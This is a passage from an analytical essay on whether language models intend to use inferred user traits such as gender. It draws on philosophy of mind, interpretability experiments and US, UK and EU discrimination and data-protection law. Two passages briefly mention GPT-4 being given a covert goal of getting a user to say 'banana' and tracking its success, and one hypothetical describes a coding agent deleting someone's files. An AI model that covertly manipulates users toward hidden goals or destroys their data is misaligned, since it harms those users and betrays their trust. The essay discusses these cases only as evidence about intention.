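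Interpretationism goes further, holding that to have beliefs and desires is just to behave in a complex way that they best explain. Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, explain that the two are attributed together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that if a person produced a chatbot's replies, we would assume they wanted to cooperate and believed their replies were cooperative. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, add a less obvious reason to attribute attitudes. Models sometimes use a new name for a new thing, which is easy to explain if the model intends the name to refer to that thing, but hard to explain if it only passes on what people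 have written, as a library does.

In the dancer's case, several combinations of belief and desire fit the model's behaviour. The model may believe that she is a woman and want to suggest work she will enjoy. It may want women to become nurses. Or it may have no view about her gender and believe that people who dance like working with others. To tell these apart, an interpreter would need to see what the model does when they would lead to different suggestions. If she mentions that she faints at the sight of blood, a model that wants her to enjoy her work should drop nursing, while one that wants women to become nurses might suggest psychiatric nursing.

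Many philosophers think that no amount of behaviour would be enough to show that a machine has intentions. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human because a huge team has stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it. Its conversation would support as rich an interpretation as a person's, yet most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat the idea that language models work like Block's machine as a hypothesis to test. They argue that the models do more, because they can blend patterns from their training text into new output. This is a good defence of language models, but it is awkward for interpretationists because it concedes that how a system produces its behaviour matters.

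Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. A small change in wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. In the tests of how race affects advice, for example, the race a model seemed to favour often depended on how researchers had signalled the client's race. An adviser determined to favour White clients wouldn't normally start favouring clients of another race because she had learned a client's race from an accent instead of a name.

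Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry another wrote yesterday. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the varied behaviour. Neither reply makes it likely that a model intends to treat women and men differently. If each conversation has its own agent, none of these agents could easily be aware of the difference in how women and men are treated. If the stable goal is to please users, stereotyped advice is at most a means to that goal.

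### Whether goals can be measured

If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, it should be possible to measure how well it predicts. Matt MacDermott and colleagues have proposed such a measure. Under it, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that its choices can be predicted by supposing it pursues that goal. A mouse that wanders through a maze at random scores zero for pursuing the cheese, and a mouse that always takes the single best route gets the maximum score.

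GPT-5's choices between male-typed and female-typed jobs make a useful example. Suppose that half of the users have a male-classed sport stored in memory and half a female-classed one. If GPT-5's goal were to match the job to the user's apparent gender, it would succeed with 82.7% of the first group and 37.5% of the second, or 60.1% overall. When there are two options and the goal correctly predicts a proportion $p$ of the choices, the improvement over tossing a coin is

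$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per choice, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1 when $p$ is 1. For $p = 0.601$ it is about 0.03. Now suppose that the goal is to recommend male-typed jobs to everyone. GPT-5 does this 72.6% of the time, which gives about 0.15 bits, five times as much. If the male-typed jobs were better paid, a goal of recommending well-paid work might do better still.

Measurements of goal-directedness depend on which goals the researcher thinks to test. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that this is unavoidable and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score describes how well a system fits the framework the researcher has chosen. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and a researcher can always describe the goal in more detail. If every path in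 the maze leads into a black hole, a mouse that seeks the hole behaves the same as one that wanders. The calculations also become unmanageable when two agents respond to each other, as a chatbot and its user do.

They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. That classifier did no better than chance. This result is good evidence against a universal detector of goals, but weaker evidence against finding a goal in one well-studied model. Separately trained networks can solve the same problem with quite different parameters, whereas probes for user traits compare activations within a single network.

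Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brains tracked their progress through a task without needing to represent the goal. A language model might similarly track how far a conversation has got without representing where it should end. They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations and accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. That seems right, because some attributions predict a model's behaviour much better than others, even if no list of candidate goals is complete.

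Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring a functional kind of intentionality to decide how much oversight a system needs. They leave open whether the system has a mind. Evaluators would score its behaviour from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), commitment over time and coherence, and the average would place the system on one of five levels. They give a hypothetical contract-drafting system an average of about 3.0, which places it on the second-highest level. They have not yet tried the test on real systems.

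Averaging may suit a test of how much supervision a system needs, but it makes the score a poor measure of intention. Purpose is what distinguishes intending a result from foreseeing it, yet a system with 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level. The score also doesn't identify the purpose. A chatbot could score highly because it is determined to finish a user's spreadsheet, and the score would not show what it does with her gender.

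### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the notes of a detective who follows him around the shop and writes down what he buys. The two may contain the same words. If butter is on both and the man comes home with margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in the notes. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while someone with an intention is supposed to make the world match it.

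Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar contrast for AI. Believing that a bank often denies loans to members of some group is very different from having that as a goal, even though both concern the same state of affairs. Chalmers calls beliefs, desires, intentions and other attitudes to a proposition "propositional attitudes", and argues that researchers need to identify the attitude as well as the content.

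The network's estimate that a user is a woman has the direction of fit of a belief. When someone else takes over the keyboard, the estimate soon changes to match the new user, and the network does not try to bring back the previous one. A state that represents "this user will become a nurse" could be either a prediction or an aim. Suppose the user says she has accepted a place at medical school. If the state is a prediction, the network should revise it, but if it is an aim, the network should try again to interest her in nursing.

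Chalmers allows that even a thermostat has a representation of the current temperature and a goal of reaching another, at least in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind. The two are easy to tell apart because the representation depends on the sensor and the goal on the dial. Probes for user traits have found something like the representation, but Chalmers notes that it is unclear how to extend probing to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

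Andreas offers a rough criterion that might help, using a scheme based on Bratman's work in which an agent forms intentions from its beliefs and desires. He suggests that a belief is generally a part of the agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, while a desire is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. An estimate of gender depends heavily on what the user has written, so it counts as a belief. A standing desire for women to become nurses would be the same whatever the user had written, and would show up only in the advice. The criterion works less well for goals a model receives during a conversation. GPT-4's goal of making a user say "banana" came from its instructions, so it depended on what the model had read as much as a belief would.

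Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For the dancer, it might read:

- Judgement (probability 0.9): the user is a woman.
- Goal: the user gets a suggestion she likes.
- Judgement (probability 0.7): she would like nursing.
- Action: recommend nursing.

This log would still not show whether the model used her gender, because the third line might be based on the dance classes alone. Chalmers therefore suggests also recording which attitudes led to which others. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough either. He points out that a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, a model that developers have trained to avoid stereotypes might represent women and nursing together in order to avoid associating them.

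### Representing gender without an aim

A state must be about something to have either direction of fit. Chalmers divides the main theories of aboutness into those that emphasise information and those that emphasise use. On information theories, a state represents what it reliably carries information about, perhaps in the conditions under which the system evolved or learned. On use theories, it represents what the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. Many philosophers now combine the two. In the best experiments on user traits, researchers have read gender from activations and then changed the output by editing those activations, which offers some evidence of both information and use.

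Theories based on information have a well-known difficulty explaining errors. If a state is active for women and also for men who talk about clothing design, one could say that it correctly represents "women or people who talk about clothing design" and is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a cleverly painted mule may make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. If clothing design activates the state only because it is linked with women, the state is about women, and Gemma's reading of the male clothing enthusiast was a mistake. If women activate the state only because they more often raise feminine topics, it is about those topics. Comparing "I" with "my neighbour" helps to distinguish these two cases.

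On a teleological theory, a state represents what training selected it to track. A writer's gender is a plausible candidate, because knowing it helps to predict the rest of the text. On a structural theory, states represent things as a map does, by standing in the same relations to one another as the things they represent. The gender readings for users' jobs fell in much the same order as the real share of women in those jobs, which is modest evidence of such a structure.

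Goldstein and Levinstein also describe work by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences from processes with hidden states. The networks' activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. In a conversation, a user's unstated gender is similar to a hidden state.

None of these theories requires an aim. A map, for example, represents a river without having one. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) similarly separates what words mean from the mental states of whatever produces them. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has not said anything about Nero. Grindrod argues that a language model's sentences are different because they belong to an existing language, in which words already have functions and histories of use, so they can be about things even if the model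 has no mental states. Freire and colleagues add that this leaves open whether a model does anything intentionally.

So the sentence "nursing would suit you" can be true or false of the dancer even if nothing in the network is trying to persuade her. But Grindrod's argument doesn't extend to the user model, because activations are not words in a public language. If they are about her gender, one of the other theories has to explain why.

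### Whether a model means what it says

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that a system trained only on text can learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and communicative intentions. They imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people. It learns to predict their messages and eventually impersonates one of them. It can make small talk, but when the other person describes a newly invented catapult, it does not know what the words refer to.

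Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass, exist only online or be larger than a house and still be a stamp, as long as people pay for it to have a letter delivered. Language models are good at learning such relations. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they point out that a sufficiently capable one could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages.

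The octopus is in a better position to learn about gender than about catapults. Like a penfriend, it knows the two people only through their writing, but people's writing contains a good deal of evidence about who they are. The thought experiment therefore does little to show that a user model could not be about the user.

Piantadosi and Hill separate two things people may mean when they say that a speaker intends something. In the semantic sense, the speaker's words come from an internal representation of their meaning. In the pragmatic sense, the speaker is trying to achieve something by saying them. Piantadosi and Hill think that language models already have semantic intent, and that they probably plan implicitly, though in a less sophisticated way than people do. Only pragmatic intent would amount to trying to steer the dancer towards nursing.

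According to Freire and colleagues, Carlos Montemayor argues that GPT-3 had no communicative intentions because it had no communicative goals or motives and could not take part in joint activities. Nuhu Osman Attah replies that a model may have such intentions in a weak sense, which requires only a certain freedom to choose within a system of options. Freire and colleagues doubt that a wide range of possible outputs is enough. A program that assembled sentences by rolling dice would also have a wide range, but nobody would say it was trying to tell them something.

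Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that words have their literal meanings only when someone produces them with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. But a model that tells the dancer that medical schools don't accept dancers seems to have told her something false. If a false statement has to be meaningful, either the model has the relevant intentions or meaning doesn't depend on them. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, instead traces the meaning of a model's output to the intentions of the model's designers. However, a designer can intend the model's words to mean what they do in English without intending it to recommend nursing to women.

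In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law that ChatGPT had drafted from a 49-word prompt. Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, argue that ChatGPT produces legal texts without any intention, and conclude that a law can exist without an intention behind its creation. The case is not a pure example of this, because the councillors presumably intended to pass the text they voted on. But text can still be meaningful and have serious effects even if the system that wrote it was not trying to achieve anything.

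### Evidence of planning inside a model

Piantadosi and Hill had little direct evidence of implicit planning when they wrote about it in 2022. Rhyming verse is a convenient test, because a poet who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word is likely to get stuck. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote couplets. Before the model started a line, its activations already represented possible rhymes for the end of it. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it", and the activations represented "rabbit" before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

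This is some of the best evidence that a network trained to predict the next token can prepare for words further ahead. The chosen rhyme works a little like one of Bratman's intentions, since it gives the model something to write towards and affects the words before it. But the plan covers only one line and is about which word to write, so it doesn't show that the model plans effects on its readers.

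The same method could help in the dancer's case. Suppose she asks for the advantages and disadvantages of medicine and nursing, and then a recommendation. If the network already represents "nursing" as its conclusion before it begins the list, researchers could suppress that representation and see whether the list becomes more favourable to medicine. If it did, the model would have been choosing its arguments to suit a conclusion, which is closer to steering her than a slight preference in a single answer would be.

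Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as code editors and web browsers, provide evidence of planning over much longer periods. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these agents break a large task into smaller ones, write and test code across many files, and try again when a plan fails. The agents often write out a plan as a list and then follow it. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent intends to carry out its plan.

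Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. The goals come from the user, each session normally starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first two seem less serious, since an employee who takes her goals from a manager still intends to achieve them, and a person with severe amnesia can intend to make a cup of tea. The third is a bigger problem for the claim that a model intends to use gender, because the behaviour of deployed chatbots mostly fits habits and simple rules.

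### The user model and Bratman's marks

Coding agents can show all three of Bratman's marks of an intended means: they work out how to achieve it, rule out plans that conflict with it, and adjust when they aren't succeeding. An estimate of a user's gender obviously does not lead a network to do any of this in order to make the user a woman. The marks are more informative about three things a model might intend to do, namely learn the user's gender, use it, or treat women and men differently. The available evidence gives these results:

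| Mark | Learning gender | Using gender | Treating women differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out how | Not met in ordinary reading | Untested | Untested |
| Rules out conflicting plans | Untested | Untested | Not met in GPT-5's job choices |
| Tracks success and adjusts | Partly met | Some evidence against | Untested |

A network forms an estimate of gender as it reads, so it doesn't have to work out how to make one. The value-of-information agents did choose their questions, but their designers built them to do so. The proposed experiment with running shoes would test whether an ordinary chatbot also works out how to find out a user's gender.

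The entry for GPT-5's job choices rests on the observation that an adviser who intended to keep women in female-typed jobs would avoid recommending other jobs to them. But GPT-5 recommended the male-typed job to most of the users whose sport suggested that they were women. It might still have had a weaker aim, such as recommending female-typed jobs to women slightly more often, but that would be a strange aim in a single conversation.

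Models' estimates of gender change when a different user takes over, as one would expect if the network were trying to get the user's gender right and tracking its success. But any belief would change in this way, so the change is weak evidence of intention. When users had stated their gender and then discussed stereotyped topics, some models' estimates moved towards the stereotype, even though someone relying on gender as a means would have a reason to remember what the user had said. GPT-4 did track its success in the "banana" case, but nobody seems to have looked for this behaviour with an inferred trait that the model had no instructions to use.

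Functionalists define a mental state by what it does in a system. On this view, the user model looks much more like a belief that sometimes affects advice than like an intention. It can influence replies, as an intention would, but a belief can do that too.

### The network or the character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating a chatbot's dialogue as role play. One can then say that the character it presents is eager to help, or wants to know more about the user, without attributing human properties to the system behind it. Freire and colleagues recommend this approach because it distinguishes fluent talk about feelings and aims from evidence that anything has them.

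The comparison with human role play is imperfect. An actor who plays Iago intends to give a performance, not to destroy Othello. If a network resembles the actor, it has intentions, though different ones from the character's. If it has no intentions, "role play" is only a metaphor for producing text in a certain style. Calling something role play also doesn't make its effects unreal, since a coding agent that is only playing a careless programmer can still delete someone's files.

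Andreas points out that a network doesn't begin a text committed to simulating any particular author. Each token it produces narrows the range of authors who might have written the text so far, and because the choice of tokens is partly random, another run could lead to a different author. Post-training makes the Assistant far more likely than other characters, so much of this is settled before a chatbot starts its reply. But the Assistant's attitude to women in medicine might still be undecided until the reply is under way. If so, neither the network nor the character intended beforehand to steer the dancer towards nursing.

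The estimate of her gender is better attributed to the network than to the character. In a standard language model, a token's activations cannot depend on later text. If the dancer describes her hobbies and only then asks the model to reply as a pirate, the network has processed the hobbies exactly as it would have for any other character. The activations may also contain an estimate that the character cannot report, as happened with the small Llama model and users' ages.

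Any intention to act on the estimate could still belong to the character. Researchers could test this by keeping the dancer's messages the same and asking the model to answer first as an adviser committed to equal treatment, and then as one who thinks medicine is for men. If the skew disappeared with the first adviser and grew with the second, an interpretationist would have some reason to attribute the second adviser's intention to the character. If the skew stayed the same with both, a better explanation would be something in the network that neither character controls, which need not be an intention.

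## Discrimination and data-protection law on inferred traits

A person who is treated worse because a model has guessed their gender may have a legal claim even if nobody intended the guess. In the United States, a claim of intentional discrimination would probably fail, but the person can sometimes bring a claim based on the discriminatory effect. Courts in the United Kingdom and the European Union can find direct discrimination, which defendants can rarely justify, without finding intention. European data-protection law restricts the processing of some inferred traits, whatever the company's aim.

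### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The American test of discriminatory purpose comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a Supreme Court case about a state law that placed every veteran who qualified for a state civil service job ahead of every qualified non-veteran. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, had passed several examinations for better jobs during her 12 years as a state employee. Each time she ranked below male veterans with lower scores. Hellman (2025) points out in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that the armed forces excluded women from most positions at the time, and that 97.7% of veterans were men.

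Feeney argued that the preference denied women the equal protection of the laws that the Constitution requires of governments. She lost seven to two. The Court accepted that the legislators could foresee the effect on women, and Justia's summary of the decision calls it "disingenuous" to say otherwise. But to have a discriminatory purpose, the legislators must have chosen the law at least partly "because of" its adverse effects on women, not merely "in spite of" them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*, the Court noted that the state had always counted servicewomen as veterans, and that the lower court had found no aim to give men an advantage.

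The Court treated foresight as evidence of intent, much as English judges do in murder cases. An inevitable effect supports a strong inference that the legislators wanted it, but other evidence can outweigh that inference. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that where the foreseeable effect was so lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex had played no part in its choice.

A developer that knows its model gives skewed advice, regrets this and releases the model anyway acts "in spite of" the skew. It therefore has no discriminatory purpose under the *Feeney* test, which has no equivalent of the Model Penal Code's "knowingly".

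*Feeney* applies to governments. Claims against private employers usually rely on statutes such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and the claimant normally has to prove a discriminatory motive. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately. The claimant doesn't have to prove a motive, but the employer can defend the practice as a business necessity. A rejected job applicant can use either theory, but the dancer may not be able to, because Title VII covers employment and she has only asked a chatbot for advice.

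### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and received no offers. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025) but let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

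In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered two federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That order does not prevent private claimants such as Mobley from suing. Workday then argued, according to HR Dive, that the federal age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. The judge disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

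The latest filings date from 10 November 2026. By then more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability. It says it is only a software vendor, its customers switch on and configure the disputed features, and there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

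The early dismissal is therefore weak evidence about machine intention. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026), explains it by saying that an algorithm "has no intent", but the phrase is Swisher's, not the court's. The defendant was a company, which can have a discriminatory purpose.

### Replacing intent with a measurement

Swisher argues that looking for a purpose is almost useless when the "decisionmaker" is a statistical process, although the people who build or deploy it may have a purpose. Disparate impact is also hard to prove if a claimant has to identify the practice responsible, because a model may combine hundreds of features and the gap may not come from any single one. Swisher would instead measure how much a system's output reveals about a protected trait.

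The measure is mutual information, which is the average amount that learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information between an applicant's race ($X$) and the recommendation ($Y$) is about 0.278 bits. It would be 0 if the recommendation gave no information about race and 1 if it identified race with certainty. If lawmakers set a ceiling of 0.1 bits, courts would presume that this model discriminates, and its user would have to justify it.

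The invented chatbot that offered suggestion A to 80% of women and 20% of men would also score 0.278 bits. GPT-5's career advice would score much better. Its rates for the male-typed job, 82.7% and 62.5%, give only about 0.04 bits if the remembered sport stands in for the user's gender and there are equal numbers of men and women.

The result is the opposite under an older American guideline, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. If recommending the male-typed job counts as selection, GPT-5 fails this test, because the lower rate is about 76% of the higher one.

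The two tests can disagree in more extreme cases. An employer that recommended one man in ten and no women would score about 0.05 bits, assuming equal numbers of male and female applicants. This is below Swisher's illustrative ceiling of 0.1 bits because most men are rejected too, so a rejection reveals little about the applicant's sex. Swisher expects agencies to adjust the ceiling, but any single ceiling will be too generous to employers that reject nearly everyone. The measurement would probably have to supplement the comparison of selection rates.

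It also would not show why an output tracks gender. A model that infers gender and a model that responds only to hobbies would get the same score if they made the same recommendations. Swisher regards this as an advantage, since claimants would no longer have to explain how the system works.

### Direct discrimination without intent

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination in roughly the way American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. The main difference is that direct discrimination requires neither intention nor blame. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) argues that direct discrimination may therefore cover some algorithms that American courts would examine only for their effects. The classification matters because companies can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate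 aim, but can rarely defend direct discrimination.

The classic British case is *James v Eastleigh* (1990). A council let people into its swimming pool free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so only he had to pay. The different pension ages disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but the House of Lords still found direct discrimination.

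British judges now look for an "exact correspondence" of this kind. Everyone a criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, though it need not disadvantage every member. The EU Court of Justice is somewhat more flexible. It has said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief may discriminate directly on grounds of religion, even though someone might wear such a sign for political reasons.

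Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, which is how well a feature allows someone to reconstruct a protected trait, from proxy use, which is whether the model relies on that feature in a way that leaves a person worse off. This distinction closely matches the experiments on language models, where linear probes measure capacity, while steering and ablation test use. To establish use, a court would look for a significant influence on the outcome, not just a background role. In one British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their relationship ended. She would not have been in the relationship had she been a man, but the tribunal held that she was dismissed because of the breakdown, not her sex.

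Taking dance classes would fail the British test for capacity because some men take them. Several cues together would not correspond exactly to gender either, and neither would a model's internal estimate, since models sometimes get a user's gender wrong.

A claimant might do better with a different kind of direct discrimination, in which a protected trait influences the decision maker's thinking, consciously or not. Errors in the model's estimate matter less here, because British law also protects people who are treated badly over a trait they are wrongly thought to have. An estimate that the user is a woman, if it changes the advice, looks more like a belief about the user, correct or mistaken, than like a rule based on pension age. Weerts and colleagues leave this kind of discrimination aside because judges have no clear test for it that would apply to a machine. Experiments that edit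 a model's estimate could help provide one, although a court would still have to accept that the estimate was part of the company's decision. The claimant would also have to show that advice to consider nursing was less favourable treatment.

In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that the most prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination belong to a third form, distinct from direct and indirect discrimination.

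### What makes a feature a proxy

Lawyers and philosophers also disagree about when a neutral feature counts as a proxy for a sensitive attribute. They test their theories on two cases. In the first, a life insurer may not use genetic information, but its algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook group for people with a genetic disease. In the second, which Hellman calls unintentional redlining, a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and disproportionately turns down Black and Latino borrowers. (Redlining originally meant a deliberate refusal to serve Black neighbourhoods.)

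*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines a feature as a proxy if its usefulness comes at least partly from its link with the protected trait. In the paper's version of the insurance case, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the insurer took members' genes into account, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It would still predict claims if the insurer took race into account instead, so it is not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers.

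This theory does less well with redlining. Hellman argues that postcodes would help to predict repayment even if the bank knew each borrower's race, because they also carry information about wealth and income. Hellman summarizes the theory as requiring a proxy to get *all* its predictive power from the protected trait, which would rule out postcodes. Prince and Schwarcz require only some of that power to come from the trait, so a postcode could still qualify if race accounted for part of its predictive power.

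On the view Hellman draws from *Feeney*, whether a trait is a proxy depends on the actor's aim. Veteran status would have been a proxy for sex if the legislators had chosen it to exclude women. Neither the insurer nor the bank has such an aim, so neither uses a proxy. Hellman observes that, on this view, machine-learning systems would almost never use proxies unless a person had told them to.

The subtitle of Gabrielle Johnson's *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), "Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional", uses the word in two senses. Nobody has to choose a proxy deliberately, but a proxy is *about* a protected group. For Johnson, a feature is about a group, and so is a proxy for it, if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against that group. Postcodes easily qualify, since past discrimination helped to determine who lives where.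 The Facebook group probably doesn't, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

Hellman replies that each theory describes a real way people use the word "proxy", and that nothing in the word itself can show which is right. People want to know whether to treat the neutral feature as if it were the protected trait. That is a normative question, and the answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman adds that Johnson's method already relies on such judgements, because Johnson takes a case's seeming "morally dubious" as a sign that it involves a proxy.

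Hellman's own answer is that a neutral feature is a proxy for a protected trait when the trait is among the causes of the treatment and using the feature expresses much the same thing as using the trait. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, expresses much the same thing as marking down women, so attendance is a proxy for sex. Redlining is more borderline. In Hellman's view, a preference for students whose parents did not go to university is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to admit more Black and Latino students.

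### Classifying an internal gender direction

All of these theories assume a neutral feature, such as a postcode, and a separate protected trait. A gender direction in a model's activations fits neither description well. It is closer to an estimate of the user's gender than to her gender itself or to a fact about her, such as her hobbies. On a common definition, which Hellman quotes, discrimination includes treating someone worse because she "is believed to have" a feature. If the estimate counts as a belief, a model that acts on it is using gender itself, and the dance classes are only evidence for the estimate.

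If the direction doesn't count as a belief, Prince and Schwarcz's theory would probably classify it as a proxy, because it seems to have survived training by helping the network predict what women and men write. Researchers could check this with users whose gender they know. If the reading still helps predict which advice women accept when researchers compare women only with other women, the direction carries something besides gender, such as an interest in stereotypically feminine topics.

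On the *Feeney* view, the direction is not a proxy as long as nobody chose it for its link with gender. But the Court spoke of a decision maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action, so a developer that discovers the direction after release and keeps it to give women different advice may then have a purpose it lacked during training.

The history of discrimination matters most for the step from "woman" to "nursing", because medical schools long excluded women. Discrimination less obviously explains why more women than men take dance classes. Johnson's theory could also cover a network that had no gender direction and linked dancing directly to nursing, if the link existed because of past discrimination. Such a network would not intend to use gender, but its use of dancing could still be about gender in Johnson's sense.

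Hellman's theory gives the least certain result. If the direction responds to gender and affects the advice, gender is plainly one of the causes of that advice. But rejecting graduates of a women's college has a public meaning that a direction among thousands of activations lacks. One could answer that the advice is public even if the computation is not, or that an estimate of gender has the same public meaning as gender itself.

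The theories also differ on whether a machine could discriminate for reasons of its own. Prince and Schwarcz assume that it cannot do so independently of any human. Hellman says that a machine-learning system has no genuine reasons, but leaves open whether some of its processes resemble acting for a reason closely enough that the law should treat them the same way. An experiment that hid a user's gender and tested whether the model took steps to find it would bear directly on that question.

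### Inferred traits under data-protection law

Discrimination law applies when someone is treated worse, but data-protection law can apply earlier, when an organisation collects or infers information about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it give extra protection to "special categories" of data. These include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. An organisation may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

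Gender, age and social class are not special categories of personal data, so the estimate that the dancer is a woman gets only the ordinary protection for personal data. An estimate that she is Muslim or has depression could fall into a special category.

The EU Court of Justice has interpreted "special category data" broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required an official to declare his interests, including his partner's name, for publication online. Although the law's purpose had nothing to do with sexuality, the Court held that publishing the name counted as processing such data because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

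In case C-252/21 (2023), Meta had combined people's Facebook accounts with records of their visits to other websites and apps, some of which related to sensitive matters. The Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the company aims to obtain sensitive information, and whether or not the information revealed is correct. When activations in the language model Gemma indicated the wrong race for a white user, the error alone would therefore not have exempted the estimate from the prohibition.

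UK guidance gives intention a larger role. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its guidance on AI that an inference is likely to be special category data if the organisation can infer the sensitive information or intends to. The same applies if the organisation intends to treat someone differently because of the inference, even if the inference is not reasonably certain. A vague guess about a user's religion might therefore fall outside the rule if it was a by-product, but not if the company intended to use it to choose which advertisements to show.

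How this applies to activations is less clear. Anyone could read the official's declaration on a public website, but reading a user's religion from a list of activations requires a probe. A regulator could avoid the problem by looking at the conversation itself. But a model could recover sensitive attributes from almost all of the simulated mental-health chats. If it is enough that such attributes can be deduced, many ordinary chat histories contain special category data, whatever the chatbot does with them. That would protect users well, but it would also make special category data much less distinct from other personal data.

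In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. An earlier, leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have excluded most inferences. The published proposal dropped that change. It would instead add an exception for special category data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. A developer that found such data would have to remove them or, if this took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using them to produce outputs. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree before the proposal can become law.

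The last condition is about use. A network estimates a user's religion anew in each conversation, so a developer cannot delete the estimate permanently, but might be able to stop it from affecting replies. Affine editing did roughly this for race and gender in the hiring experiments.

### Placing fault on people and firms

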